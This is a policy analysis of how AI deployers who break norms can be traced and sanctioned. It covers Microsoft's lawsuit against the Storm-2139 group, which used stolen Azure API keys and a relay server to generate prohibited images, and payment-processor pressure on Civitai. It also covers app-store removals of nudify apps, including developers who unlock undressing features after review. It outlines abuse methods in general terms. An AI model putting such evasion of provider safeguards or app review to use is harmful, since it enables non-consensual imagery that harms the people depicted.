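The argument is persuasive about what Shambaugh could do alone, but it doesn't establish that the operator was untraceable. GitHub or a model provider may have held payment details or network addresses, and neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder mentions anyone asking a court to order their release. Nguyen and colleagues allow that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes, and a court order might have been enough of a change.

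### How Microsoft traced Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. It found that the keys had been stolen from several companies, and it later went to court. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139. Its members built a simple program for requesting images and an intermediary server that passed the requests to Microsoft with stolen keys attached. According to the complaint, they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

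Microsoft's logs pointed to the customers whose keys had been stolen, so it needed other evidence to identify the group using them. The group had used websites, public code repositories and a rented Amazon server, and its members kept the same aliases in different places. For example, Microsoft linked the alias "Fiz" to stolen keys and to a website and a repository that distributed the image program.

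Microsoft sued ten unnamed "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024 (filing date from Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). This let it use the court's powers before it knew whom it was suing. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. According to the complaint, Microsoft later learned names through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the legal process by which a party to a lawsuit can demand evidence, including records that other companies hold.

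Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes new leads the seizure produced. Members began to speculate about one another's identities, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Such tips are weak evidence by themselves, since a guilty person has a reason to accuse someone else. They become more useful when they match records the sender couldn't have altered.

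In February 2025, seven months after discovering the misuse, Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The complaint still listed the group's customers only by alias or apparent country.

Attribution succeeded for some of the suppliers, but much less for the people who had asked for the images. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. In a later summary, it reported that it had seized domains and cut off the group's revenue, but it mentioned no arrests. On the same page, Microsoft reported that an Egyptian court had imposed prison sentences of two to three years in another case, against a group that sold phishing kits.

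#### What made the lawsuit possible

Microsoft could sue because it was a victim itself. It sued under laws against computer break-ins, bypassing copyright protections, trademark violations and racketeering, among others. Most of these laws wouldn't apply to someone who lawfully downloads an open-weight model and uses it to make the same images.

The Virginia court also needed a legal basis for hearing a case against people overseas. Microsoft argued that the group had chosen .org and .net website addresses, whose registries are in Virginia, and had saved images on a server there. In a 2026 case against two malware operations, Microsoft similarly asked a court to order the companies that manage internet addresses to hand over or disable the defendants' domains and preserve their contents. A deployer that uses no American services would be harder to reach this way.

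Cost is another obstacle. Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months on the Storm-2139 investigation, which few volunteers or small companies could afford.

### How much confidence a sanction requires

A single test can flag more innocent deployers than guilty ones, as can the automated checks on a provider's logs. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 deployers are in breach, and a test catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 2% of compliant deployers. It flags 18 violators and about 20 compliant deployers, so just under half of those flagged are guilty.

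A second test with the same error rates raises the share of flagged deployers who are guilty to about 98%, provided its mistakes are independent of the first test's. About 16 of the 18 violators flagged the first time fail again, compared with an average of 0.4 of the 20 or so innocent deployers.

| Evidence | Violators flagged | Compliers flagged | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
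| Two independent tests | 16.2 | 0.4 | 98% |
| Two tests that often make the same mistakes | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |

The last row assumes that half the deployers wrongly flagged by the first test also fail the second. This could easily happen if both tests compare a service's answers with those of an official model, because an unusual system prompt could produce a false result in both. A fingerprint and a billing record are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

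If only two of the 1,000 deployers were in breach, a deployer that failed two independent tests would still have a one-in-five chance of being innocent. A single check can be very unreliable. In an automated security scan of OpenClaw, 615 of the 680 initial findings were probably false alarms, according to *Auditable Agents* (2026).

Requiring two tests lets two more violators escape, but this seems worthwhile under the earlier deterrence formula. If everyone takes the tests each month and a breach earns $20,000, the required sanction rises only from about $22,700 to $24,700, while the expected cost to a deployer that complies falls from about $455 a month to $10.

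#### Matching the evidence to the penalty

Let *p* be the probability that a deployer is guilty, *B* the benefit of sanctioning a guilty deployer, and *H* the harm of sanctioning an innocent one. The sanction does more good than harm, on average, when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a wrongful sanction does as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* need only exceed 50%. If it does 19 times as much harm, *p* must exceed 95%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula suggests rough standards for different penalties:

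- A single failed test justifies a repeat test or a request for an explanation, since a mistake costs little.
- A short suspension might require 80% confidence, or less if the breach is causing serious harm.
- Closing an account or ending payment services might require 95%, because a wrongly accused firm could lose its business.
- Publishing someone's name might require 99%, because a later correction may not repair the damage.

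In the first example, two independent tests would be enough to close an account but not to publish a name. Publishing a name also requires identifying the account's owner, which a host doesn't need to do to close the account. If investigators are 98% sure that a service broke the norm but only 90% sure who runs it, they should be about 88% sure that they have the right person.

American civil courts use a seemingly more lenient standard, usually requiring only that a claim be more likely true than not, but they can compel evidence and they hear the accused deployer's reply if it gives one. A payment firm that acts on a test result might do neither. Microsoft's own procedure includes some of this protection. It usually notifies Azure customers of confirmed abuse and lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends them, with exceptions for severe or repeated abuse.

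### Identifiers for agents

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and would require platforms to enforce this. *Signed requests* are one way to make agents traceable. The agent's software uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each message. A website checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone can see. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way.

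The signature can be traced to a named person only if someone has recorded who owns the key. Shambaugh proposed a simple version of this kind of proof when looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. A person claiming to run the agent could privately send him a unique code, then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without identifying the operator.

Signatures can fail in the same ways as accounts, because a thief can steal a signing key and a fraudster can fool whoever issues keys. internetcases describes a lawsuit in which Microsoft alleged that two people created more than 580 fraudulent business accounts to obtain software-signing certificates, then sold the certificates to criminals who used them to make malware look legitimate. A website that accepted every valid signature would also have accepted this malware.

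Even a genuine signature doesn't explain why an agent acted as it did. *Auditable Agents* found an OpenClaw "skill", a set of add-on instructions, that could download and run unverified code. Investigators couldn't trace the resulting actions back through the skill's origins. The operator in such a case might be careless or a victim of whoever wrote the code. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) recommends that agents record what they saw, what authority they used and which outside components influenced the result. These records would help distinguish a careless operator from a victim, if the operator couldn't rewrite them.

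### The privacy objection

Many people have good reasons to run an AI system anonymously. A journalist may use an agent to investigate a powerful company, and a dissident may use one to publish under a repressive government. A list of every deployer's identity would be valuable to hackers and to officials who wanted to find critics. Exposure can lead to harassment, as it did for Microsoft's lawyers when members of Storm-2139 posted the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs online.

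Identity checks may also burden mainly honest deployers, who would hand over their documents, while criminals would buy false accounts or run open-weight models without registering.

One reply is to require identifiers only from deployers whose systems affect strangers. A person who uses a model privately at home wouldn't need one, but someone whose agent posts on public websites would. This protects most private use, although it doesn't help journalists or dissidents.

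A better reply for them is an identifier that conceals the deployer's name unless there is a breach. It might work like this:

1. An independent registry checks the deployer's identity and issues a credential under a pseudonym.
2. The agent signs its messages with the credential. Websites can see that it is valid but not whose it is.
3. The registry encrypts the deployer's real name and divides the decryption key among three organisations, so that any two can unlock it together but none can do so alone.
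4. After a serious breach, the victim submits evidence to a court or an agreed panel. If the evidence meets the required standard, two of the organisations unlock the name.

With such a system, Shambaugh could have reported MJ Rathbun's pseudonym and asked for the operator's name. An operator who had done nothing wrong would have stayed anonymous. But the registry would see each deployer's documents when it checked them, so it would have to delete them afterwards and protect itself against hacking. Governments could also press the organisations to unlock names for other purposes. Choosing organisations in different countries would make this harder, though it could slow down legitimate requests.

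The standard of evidence matters a great deal because an exposed name can't be made secret again. In the earlier example, if the panel unlocked names after one failed test, it would expose about 20 innocent deployers along with 18 guilty ones.

If an agent uses the same pseudonym on every website, the sites can combine their records and perhaps work out who its operator is. The registry could issue a different pseudonym for each site, but then a site that banned an agent couldn't warn others about it. Instead, the registry would have to cancel all the operator's credentials, which would give it considerable power over who can run an agent in public.

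## Choosing who imposes the sanction and what they withdraw

Once investigators have identified a deployer in breach, somebody has to impose a sanction on it. Few sanctioners can fine a deployer or seize its property. Most can only stop supplying something it uses, such as a model, a server or card processing, and the deployer will then look for a replacement.

### The value of a service net of substitutes

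Losing a service costs a deployer

value of the service − value of the best substitute,

plus whatever it spends on switching. Suppose an image service makes a profit of $30,000 a month while it accepts cards. If its payment firm cuts it off, it can take cryptocurrency instead, but many customers leave and profit falls to $12,000. The sanction costs it $18,000 a month. At the earlier discount rate of 1% a month, a permanent loss of that size is worth about $1.8 million today, which is more than the $1.33 million needed to deter the $20,000 breach in the first example.

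If the service finds another card processor after three months and spends $10,000 on the move, the same action by the payment firm costs it only about $64,000. With the same gap of 1.5 percentage points between *q1* and *q0*, that threat deters only breaches that earn less than about $960 a month.

A sanctioner that already knows about a breach can also let the deployer choose between stopping the breach and losing the service. The chance of detection then doesn't affect the choice. If part of the $30,000 comes from the breach, the deployer does better to stop only if that part is less than $18,000.

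### What each sanctioner can withdraw

The speeds below are rough, because they depend on contracts and on how much evidence the sanctioner wants.

| Sanctioner | What it can withdraw | How fast | Deployers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream provider | Access to a closed model | Minutes to days | API deployers |
| Model-hosting site | Downloads and publishing accounts | Hours to days | Those who publish models or still need to download them |
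| Cloud firm | Rented servers | Days | Those who don't own their hardware |
| Payment firm | Card payments | Days, sometimes after months of warnings | Those who sell to the public |
| Insurer | Cover, or a low premium | Usually at the yearly renewal | Businesses that need cover |
| Business customer | Its orders | Immediately or when the contract ends | Those who sell to businesses |
| Court or regulator | Money, property or permission to operate | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment | Those with staff, assets or suppliers in the country |

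App stores have a similar power over deployers that reach their users through phones.

An upstream provider can act fastest by closing a deployer's API account, but the deployer may be able to switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one. If its product works nearly as well on either, it loses little more than the cost of rebuilding the product, whereas a company that sells access to one particular model could lose its whole business.

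The developer of an open-weight model can't revoke anyone's access, but it can still influence companies that host the model publicly. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models, banned sexually explicit uses of its newer models from July 31, 2025. By July 30, the model-sharing site Civitai had stopped offering those models in its online image generator, along with 563 models built on them. But users could still download the 563 models and run them on their own computers. Civitai also lost little from the change, because people had rarely used those models and the policy didn't affect the older, more popular versions.

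Cloud firms can impose a smaller penalty before they end a contract. OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power, first added a filter that stopped its users from generating sexually explicit images. It then ended the relationship, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai tightened its own moderation in the same few days. It evidently found another supplier, since it still ran a generator in 2025.

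Business customers don't always want to leave a deployer, because they may have fewer suppliers to choose from than the deployer has customers. A hospital that has spent a year connecting an AI system to its records would harm itself as well as the deployer by leaving. A customer with a short contract and several alternative suppliers can threaten to leave more credibly.

Courts and regulators can seize a deployer's money as well as refuse to deal with it, and the deployer can't replace that money by changing suppliers. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that even small countries can enforce their rules against deployers within their borders. They expect AI applications to come from many smaller firms that lack the market power that has helped large technology companies resist regulators. Firms that follow the rules also have a reason to act against competitors that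 don't.

That seems plausible for a local company that runs a hospital's chatbot, but less so for an image service with foreign owners, foreign servers and anonymous customers. Hacker and colleagues themselves consider it much harder for most countries to enforce rules against the developers of the underlying models, who usually operate from abroad. They suggest that countries cooperate on international technical standards instead.

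### Insurance as a sanction

An insurer can charge careless deployers more if it can tell which ones they are. Suppose a careless deployer has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. Their expected claims are $100,000 and $25,000 a year. If the insurer charges each deployer a premium equal to its expected claims, the careless one has a reason to spend up to $75,000 a year on becoming careful.

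If the insurer can't tell careful deployers from careless ones and half its customers are careless, it has to charge everyone $62,500. Careful deployers then overpay by $37,500, and nobody gains by improving. Internal practices such as testing are hard for an insurer to observe, but it can require test results or an inspection as a condition of cover.

Insurers can also exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A blanket exclusion is a poor sanction because it treats careful and careless deployers alike. It does expose a firm with assets to the full cost of any claim, but a judgment-proof firm couldn't have paid the claim.

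Some insurers do price AI risks separately. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover for failures of AI systems through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and assesses each system before covering it. That could reward a deployer for better testing. However, neither Armilla's policies nor Verisk's clauses are evidence that any deployer has changed its conduct, and policies for accidental failures aren't designed to deal with people who break norms on purpose. Insurers probably have the most leverage where a law or a large customer requires cover, since other deployers can go without it.

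### API deployers and self-hosters

A provider can close an API deployer's account, but it can't cut off a self-hoster, which runs open weights on its own machine. A self-hoster that sells a service still needs customers and a way to take payment.

Even people who only publish models may depend on payments. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined 23,947 image models on eight sites and found links to outside platforms on 5,405 of them. The most common links led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where creators sell images, better versions of their models or training services. One group, linked to 668 models, advertised 914 completed commissions. Patreon or a payment firm could penalise such a seller without knowing who downloaded the models. Either would have less influence over the makers of the other 18,542 models, although some of them may earn money in ways not shown on their pages.

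Someone who runs open weights privately and sells nothing is much harder to penalise. If a hosting site closes their account, they can still use the copy on their disk, so they lose only future downloads. If a new model would be worth $30 a month more to them than the old one, the ban deprives them of $30 a month in value, and only until they find the new model somewhere else.

If someone publishes a fake nude image they made, a social network can close the account that posted it, and the victim may be able to sue if they learn who made it. But a person who shows the images to nobody has no supplier, customer or audience whose withdrawal would hurt. A court could still punish that person if the images are illegal to make or possess, but the police would first have to find out about the images.

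### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai is a site for sharing image models. It is also a deployer, because it runs an online generator where users pay for images in an on-site currency called Buzz. Most of the models are *adapters*, small files that teach a larger image model a particular style, character or person. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 221,304 of Civitai's adapters and found that about 15% were designed to replicate particular individuals.

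Civitai had always banned users from making non-consensual pornography on the site. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025), the rule achieved little because people could download a model of a YouTuber and another of a sex act, then combine them on their own computers.

According to a statement Civitai (2025) published in October, payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Better moderation would not have satisfied them. Civitai instead tightened its rules on April 23. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stopped paying creators for content featuring real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes adding, within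 hours, several new content categories that payment processors wanted.

Civitai's new rules didn't satisfy the processor. *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (Civitai, 2025) announced on May 20 that card payments would stop that Friday, and an update reported that the processor had left a day early, on May 22. Civitai kept the rules because other processors, which specialise in riskier businesses, wouldn't talk to it without them.

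On the same day, Civitai banned every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual sexual images that President Trump had signed that week, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to payment firms. But the prospective payment partners set the deadline, and Civitai had begun restricting such content a month earlier under pressure from processors.

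#### How much the sanction cost

Civitai turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. If every buyer had spent the same amount, the substitutes would have preserved 47% of sales.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Civitai had urged users to stock up on Buzz and buy annual memberships before card payments stopped, so some who bought nothing in September may still have been customers. Others may have left because of the ban on depicting real people rather than because they couldn't pay by card.

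Civitai still refused to remove all adult content from its main site, perhaps because doing so would have cost it even more. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of new images rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. If sales followed roughly the same pattern, giving up adult content would have been worse for Civitai than losing half its buyers.

Civitai eventually split the business. In October 2025 it relaunched Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content, with card payments through Stripe. In April 2026 it moved mature content from civitai.com to a new site, civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says the new site takes only cryptocurrency, though Sogni competes with Civitai for users. Both sites were still active in November 2026, when the weekly updates in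 Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) included a new service for commissioning custom models.

### Where the banned models went

A sanction may cause *displacement*, in which an activity moves to another service instead of ending. Civitai's users began organising before the ban on depicting real people. They downloaded models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, using software that could copy them in batches. The copies had bland names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed where to find them.

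404 Media used a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the known copies were about a tenth at most. More may have survived, since archivists were still adding models, some copies may have been on other sites, and anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. People may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the known copies would account for much more than a tenth of the use.

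The ban still caused some disruption. Maiberg quotes a prolific maker of non-consensual images who complained that the ban "really" affected them, and a member of the archiving project who said thousands of models couldn't be backed up. But *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that making a new model of a person takes little time, computing power or expertise. Deleting a model therefore delays a determined user but doesn't prevent them from making another.

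Wang and colleagues tracked displacement across more sites, up to May 2026. They counted 23,947 models whose pages advertised uses that at least one of seven major sites prohibits or restricts. This broad category includes ordinary pornography and copyrighted characters, and only 935 of the models offered likenesses of real people.

Wang and colleagues' largest monthly spike in new models was in April 2025. About 62% of that month's models were on CivArchive, an index that points to files stored elsewhere, and 79% of those had arrived from Civitai on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but so many models arriving in one day looks more like bulk copying than many creators deciding to leave. Creators also kept using Civitai, adding 451 models of this kind there in April and 446 in May.

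CivArchive also listed 997 models that Civitai had already removed, so removing a model from one site often fails to make it unavailable. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happens because they couldn't count the removed models that left no trace.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore have disrupted much of that part of the archive by reviewing those accounts, without finding the many people who downloaded the files.

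#### Tensor.Art

Many of Civitai's users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site that let people import models directly from Civitai. In July 2025, Tensor.Art announced that within 72 hours it would restrict adult content and models of celebrities, and switch off the import feature. It blamed requirements from card organisations and regulators, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

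Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary, but they seem to have lasted. *Civitai vs Tensor.Art* (2026), a product comparison, states that Tensor.Art removed all adult content in November 2025 and moved it to TensorHub, a paid service. The comparison is wrong on other points, including whether users can train models on Civitai, so its account of Tensor.Art may also be unreliable.

Tensor.Art's rule change made the sanction on Civitai's users more costly, even though Civitai did nothing new. Suppose someone who makes AI models of celebrities earned $1,000 a month on Civitai and could have earned $800 on Tensor.Art. Civitai's ban alone would cost that person $200 a month. If Tensor.Art also bans the models and the next best site pays $300, the cost rises to $700.

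### Whether payment firms should decide

The Civitai case is good evidence that a private sanctioner can change a deployer's rules quickly. Civitai banned real people about four months after the ultimatum, and its two major rule changes came a month apart. The ban also went well beyond the original harm. It covered real people in any context, including family-friendly images and fan art of Indiana Jones as played by Harrison Ford. Two of the deleted models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might reasonably want those for satire.

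Critics argue that payment firms should not make such decisions, because nobody elected them and a company that loses card payments may have nowhere to appeal. Payment firms have also treated lawful adult businesses harshly for years. In a survey quoted in 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn*, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said Stripe had banned them. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard over its treatment of sex workers. Civitai wants to build a decentralised network of sites that no payment processor or government could shut down.

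Defenders can reply that a payment firm takes part in every sale it processes, and shouldn't have to help sell tools for abusing people. Waiting for a court would also have left the victims unprotected for longer. Civitai had a rule against non-consensual pornography for years while its users downloaded what they needed to make it. It removed the models of real people only when its access to card payments was at stake.

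The reply is convincing about non-consensual images but doesn't justify the demand to remove all adult content. How much say a payment firm should have also depends on what alternatives deployers have. If a deployer can choose among 20 processors, one firm's refusal does it little harm and is close to an ordinary business decision. But if nearly every processor follows the same few card networks, a refusal can determine which lawful businesses survive, and the case for requiring narrow rules and a right of appeal is stronger.

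A narrower rule was possible. The harm came from sexual images of people who hadn't consented, but the January ultimatum covered all adult content, and the May ban covered real people even when fully clothed. When Civitai announced the ban, it said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let it restore models of people who had agreed to them.

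## Getting independent sanctioners to act on the same breach

A host that closes a deployer's account loses a customer and may have to argue with the customer's lawyers. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the women whose photographs the deployer's service would have altered. If the deployer finds another host within a week, the first host has given up the revenue without ending the breach.

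### Why a sanctioner may prefer to wait

A sanctioner does better by acting when

*d* × *b* + *L* > *c*.

*c* is what the sanction costs the sanctioner each month in lost revenue and trouble. *b* is what the end of the breach would be worth to it, and *d* is how much its own action raises the chance that the breach ends. *L* is the expected cost of lawsuits, fines and bad publicity that it avoids by no longer serving a violator.

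Suppose a host earns $3,000 a month from an image service. Ending the breach would be worth $1,000 a month to the host, perhaps because customers would trust hosting companies more. But the service can easily move to another host, so refusing to serve it raises the chance of ending the breach by only 10 percentage points. The host would give up $3,000 a month for an expected gain of $100. It will refuse only if keeping the customer exposes it to at least $2,900 a month in other costs.

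More hosts make this worse, because *d* shrinks as the service has more places to go. The last host to hold out may even profit by taking the customers the others turned away.

Sanctioners also know different things. If a host has run one of the two independent tests from the earlier example and a payment firm has run the other, neither has enough evidence to close an account, though together they do. They need to share their test results, because if each hears only that the other is suspicious, both may close the account based on the same test.

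### How strangers can keep one another honest

Economists have studied a harder version of this problem, in which people can't recognise the person they are dealing with. Their usual model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In every round, the members of a large group pair up at random and play. They see what their partner does but not who the partner is.

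*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that such a group can still cooperate. Everyone starts out honest, but a player who meets a cheat starts cheating too. That player's later partners do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches whoever started it, so a patient player will not cheat first.

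Cheating spreads quickly because the number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first. After *t* rounds, the share of *N* players who are still honest is about (1 − 1/*N*) raised to the power 2*ᵗ*. In a group of 1,000, nearly two-thirds are cheating after 10 rounds and over 99.9% after 13. A group of a million takes only about 10 rounds longer, so patient players can sustain cooperation even in quite large groups.

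However, one mistake can have the same effect as deliberate cheating. If each of 1,000 players makes a mistake once in every 1,000 rounds on average, there is a 63% chance that someone does in the first round, and about ten rounds later most of the group has stopped cooperating.

Ellison found ways to limit the damage. In one, the whole group occasionally starts afresh in response to a random public signal, which lets cooperation survive a small amount of error. But Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that this holds only if errors become rare while the group stays the same size, and fails if the group keeps growing while each member's error rate stays the same.

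A few players who always cheat do even more damage. If each player has a small, fixed chance of being one of them, cooperation in a large anonymous group collapses almost completely, however patient everyone else is. One more cheat barely changes what the others experience, so an ordinary player can cheat too without consequences. Wolitzky describes a similar result for groups whose members recognise one another, if any given pair rarely meets.

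A payment firm that drops all image services after trouble with one behaves rather like a player in the infection model.

Kandori's second result avoids this because every player has a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes with the player's conduct according to fixed rules. Partners can then punish a player who cheats and go on cooperating with everyone else. A mistake harms only the player who made it, and the rules can restore that player's standing later.

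#### Records that a deployer can shed

A label works only if its owner can't easily get rid of it. On many websites, someone with a bad record can open a new account under another name. Wolitzky explains that an established player can then never be worse off than a newcomer, which limits how much anyone can lose by cheating. One remedy is to make newcomers accept worse terms at first.

For example, a host might charge new image services an extra $2,000 a month for six months. A service that abandoned a bad record and started again as a new service would then pay an extra $12,000. Honest newcomers would pay the same, though the host could refund those that completed the six months without a breach.

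Letting players delete individual entries is also dangerous. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, modelled a market in which players can erase bad signals about themselves, as a restaurant might by paying a customer to withdraw a review. A player that can always erase the latest entry never has to end up with a worse record than it has now. Only the hope of a better record can motivate it to cooperate, and once it has the best record available, it has no reason to. Pei proved that players who stay in such a market long enough almost never cooperate.

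### A record-keeper without the power to punish

Someone has to keep the records, but they don't need the power to punish anyone. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models such a record-keeper, inspired by the judges who settled disputes between merchants in medieval Europe. Merchants travelled long distances to the Champagne fairs in France, and a judge there could do little to a merchant who cheated a customer and went home.

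The model begins with traders who know everything about one another's behaviour. Suppose an honest trade earns each side $1,000, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns $1,500 and the partner loses $1,000. The next trader the cheat meets must cheat in return, even though that trader was not the victim. The offender must trade honestly in that exchange, and then returns to good standing. A trader who does not punish the offender becomes the next target.

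Cheating gains the offender an extra $500 today but turns a $1,000 profit on the next trade into a $1,000 loss. This deters anyone for whom a dollar at the next trade is worth at least 25 cents today. An offender must be more patient to accept the punishment instead of cheating again, valuing that dollar at 50 cents or more. The arrangement works even if the same two merchants never meet twice.

In a large community, it would take far too much effort for everybody to follow everybody else's dealings. Milgrom and colleagues give this job to a judge, who hears complaints and keeps track of traders who have defied a judgment. Other merchants punish those traders by refusing to trade with them.

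Such a system has to persuade merchants to do several things that cost them money: check a stranger's record, boycott those with bad records, bring evidence when somebody cheats them, and pay what the judge says they owe. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by tying what is good for the community to something each merchant wants. A merchant who doesn't ask about a partner's record before trading can't bring a dispute about that trade to the judge. Merchants therefore check records to protect themselves, and their fees pay for the judge. The system breaks down if enquiries, hearings and evidence cost too much compared with the profits from trade.

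A registry for AI deployers could work the same way. A law might protect a payment firm from claims over a deployer's hidden breaches, but only if the firm had searched the registry before accepting the deployer as a customer. The registry could also hear complaints from people depicted in fake sexual images and award compensation. An unpaid award would stay on the deployer's record until it paid. This would give victims a reason to bring evidence and deployers a reason to settle.

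The history behind the model is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on the policies of public authorities. This doesn't affect the model's logic, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that merchants could enforce contracts without the state.

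### App stores and apps that undress people

Apple and Google both ban apps that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps that came up, along with others from a list that CNBC shared. It used AI-generated pictures of fictional women. The group's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports 55 offending apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store. Of these, 38 were on both, so there were 64 different apps.

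The group's broad definition included apps that would put a woman in a bikini, and the group judged some paid apps by their advertised templates without testing the apps. Some of the 64 might therefore comply with the narrower norm drafted earlier, which covered only nudity and sexual acts.

Both companies asked for the list and began removing apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28, although the researchers counted 27, and it warned the developers of other apps. Google removed 31. Each store removed a little over half of the apps on its list, apparently within days.

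The researchers needed only a search bar and some pictures, and either company could have run the same tests. The stores had a rule, an easy way to detect breaches and the power to act, but they removed these apps only after outsiders had identified them to the stores and were about to tell the public.

In April, the group published a second set of tests. Using new accounts, it entered seven search terms in each store and tested the first ten results for each. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, 18 of the 46 apps found on Apple's store and 20 of the 49 on Google's could undress women in images. Both stores had also sold advertisements for such apps. This time Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

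These figures don't show whether the problem had grown since January, because the group had chosen the apps differently. Three of the apps in Google's results had also been on the January list. Two no longer produced nudes when the researchers retested them, but they still produced bikini pictures. The third app's lawyer said Google had investigated it after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. Being named had changed what some apps produced, but Google and the researchers still disagreed about what counted as a breach.

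#### What the stores earn

The apps in the January report had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, according to estimates by the analytics firm AppMagic. Apple and Google take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps, so their combined share was probably no more than about $35 million. The apps in the April report had earned $122 million, but the two totals can't be added because some apps were in both reports.

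The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this income may explain why the companies weren't more vigilant, and it certainly gives them no reason to look harder. But $35 million over several years is very little to two companies that each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a store doesn't lose all of its commission when it removes an app, since some users will pay for another app in the same store. The work of checking thousands of apps and arguing with their developers may matter more. It may also matter more that leaving an app up did the stores almost no harm until someone made a list. In the earlier formula, *c* was small but still larger than *L*.

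In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported a much larger figure. The group set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and found 135 apps that the accounts could download, which together had earned $3.9 billion. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, treats this as Apple and Google's revenue, but it is the apps' total earnings, and a 30% share would be at most about $1.2 billion. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, so many of them were probably popular photo and video editors that people mostly used for purposes other than nudifying. A store has far more to lose by removing one of those than by removing an obscure app that only nudifies.

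#### Raising the cost of inaction

In July, San Francisco's city attorney tried to change the stores' incentives by sending both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple then removed several apps, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). In October, three days after the watchdog group asked Apple to comment on its latest findings, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate images and tightened its rules on hidden features.

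By then, some developers had found a way around the stores' reviews by submitting an ordinary photo editor and switching on the undressing tools after approval. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November researchers uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that did this, and traced it to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

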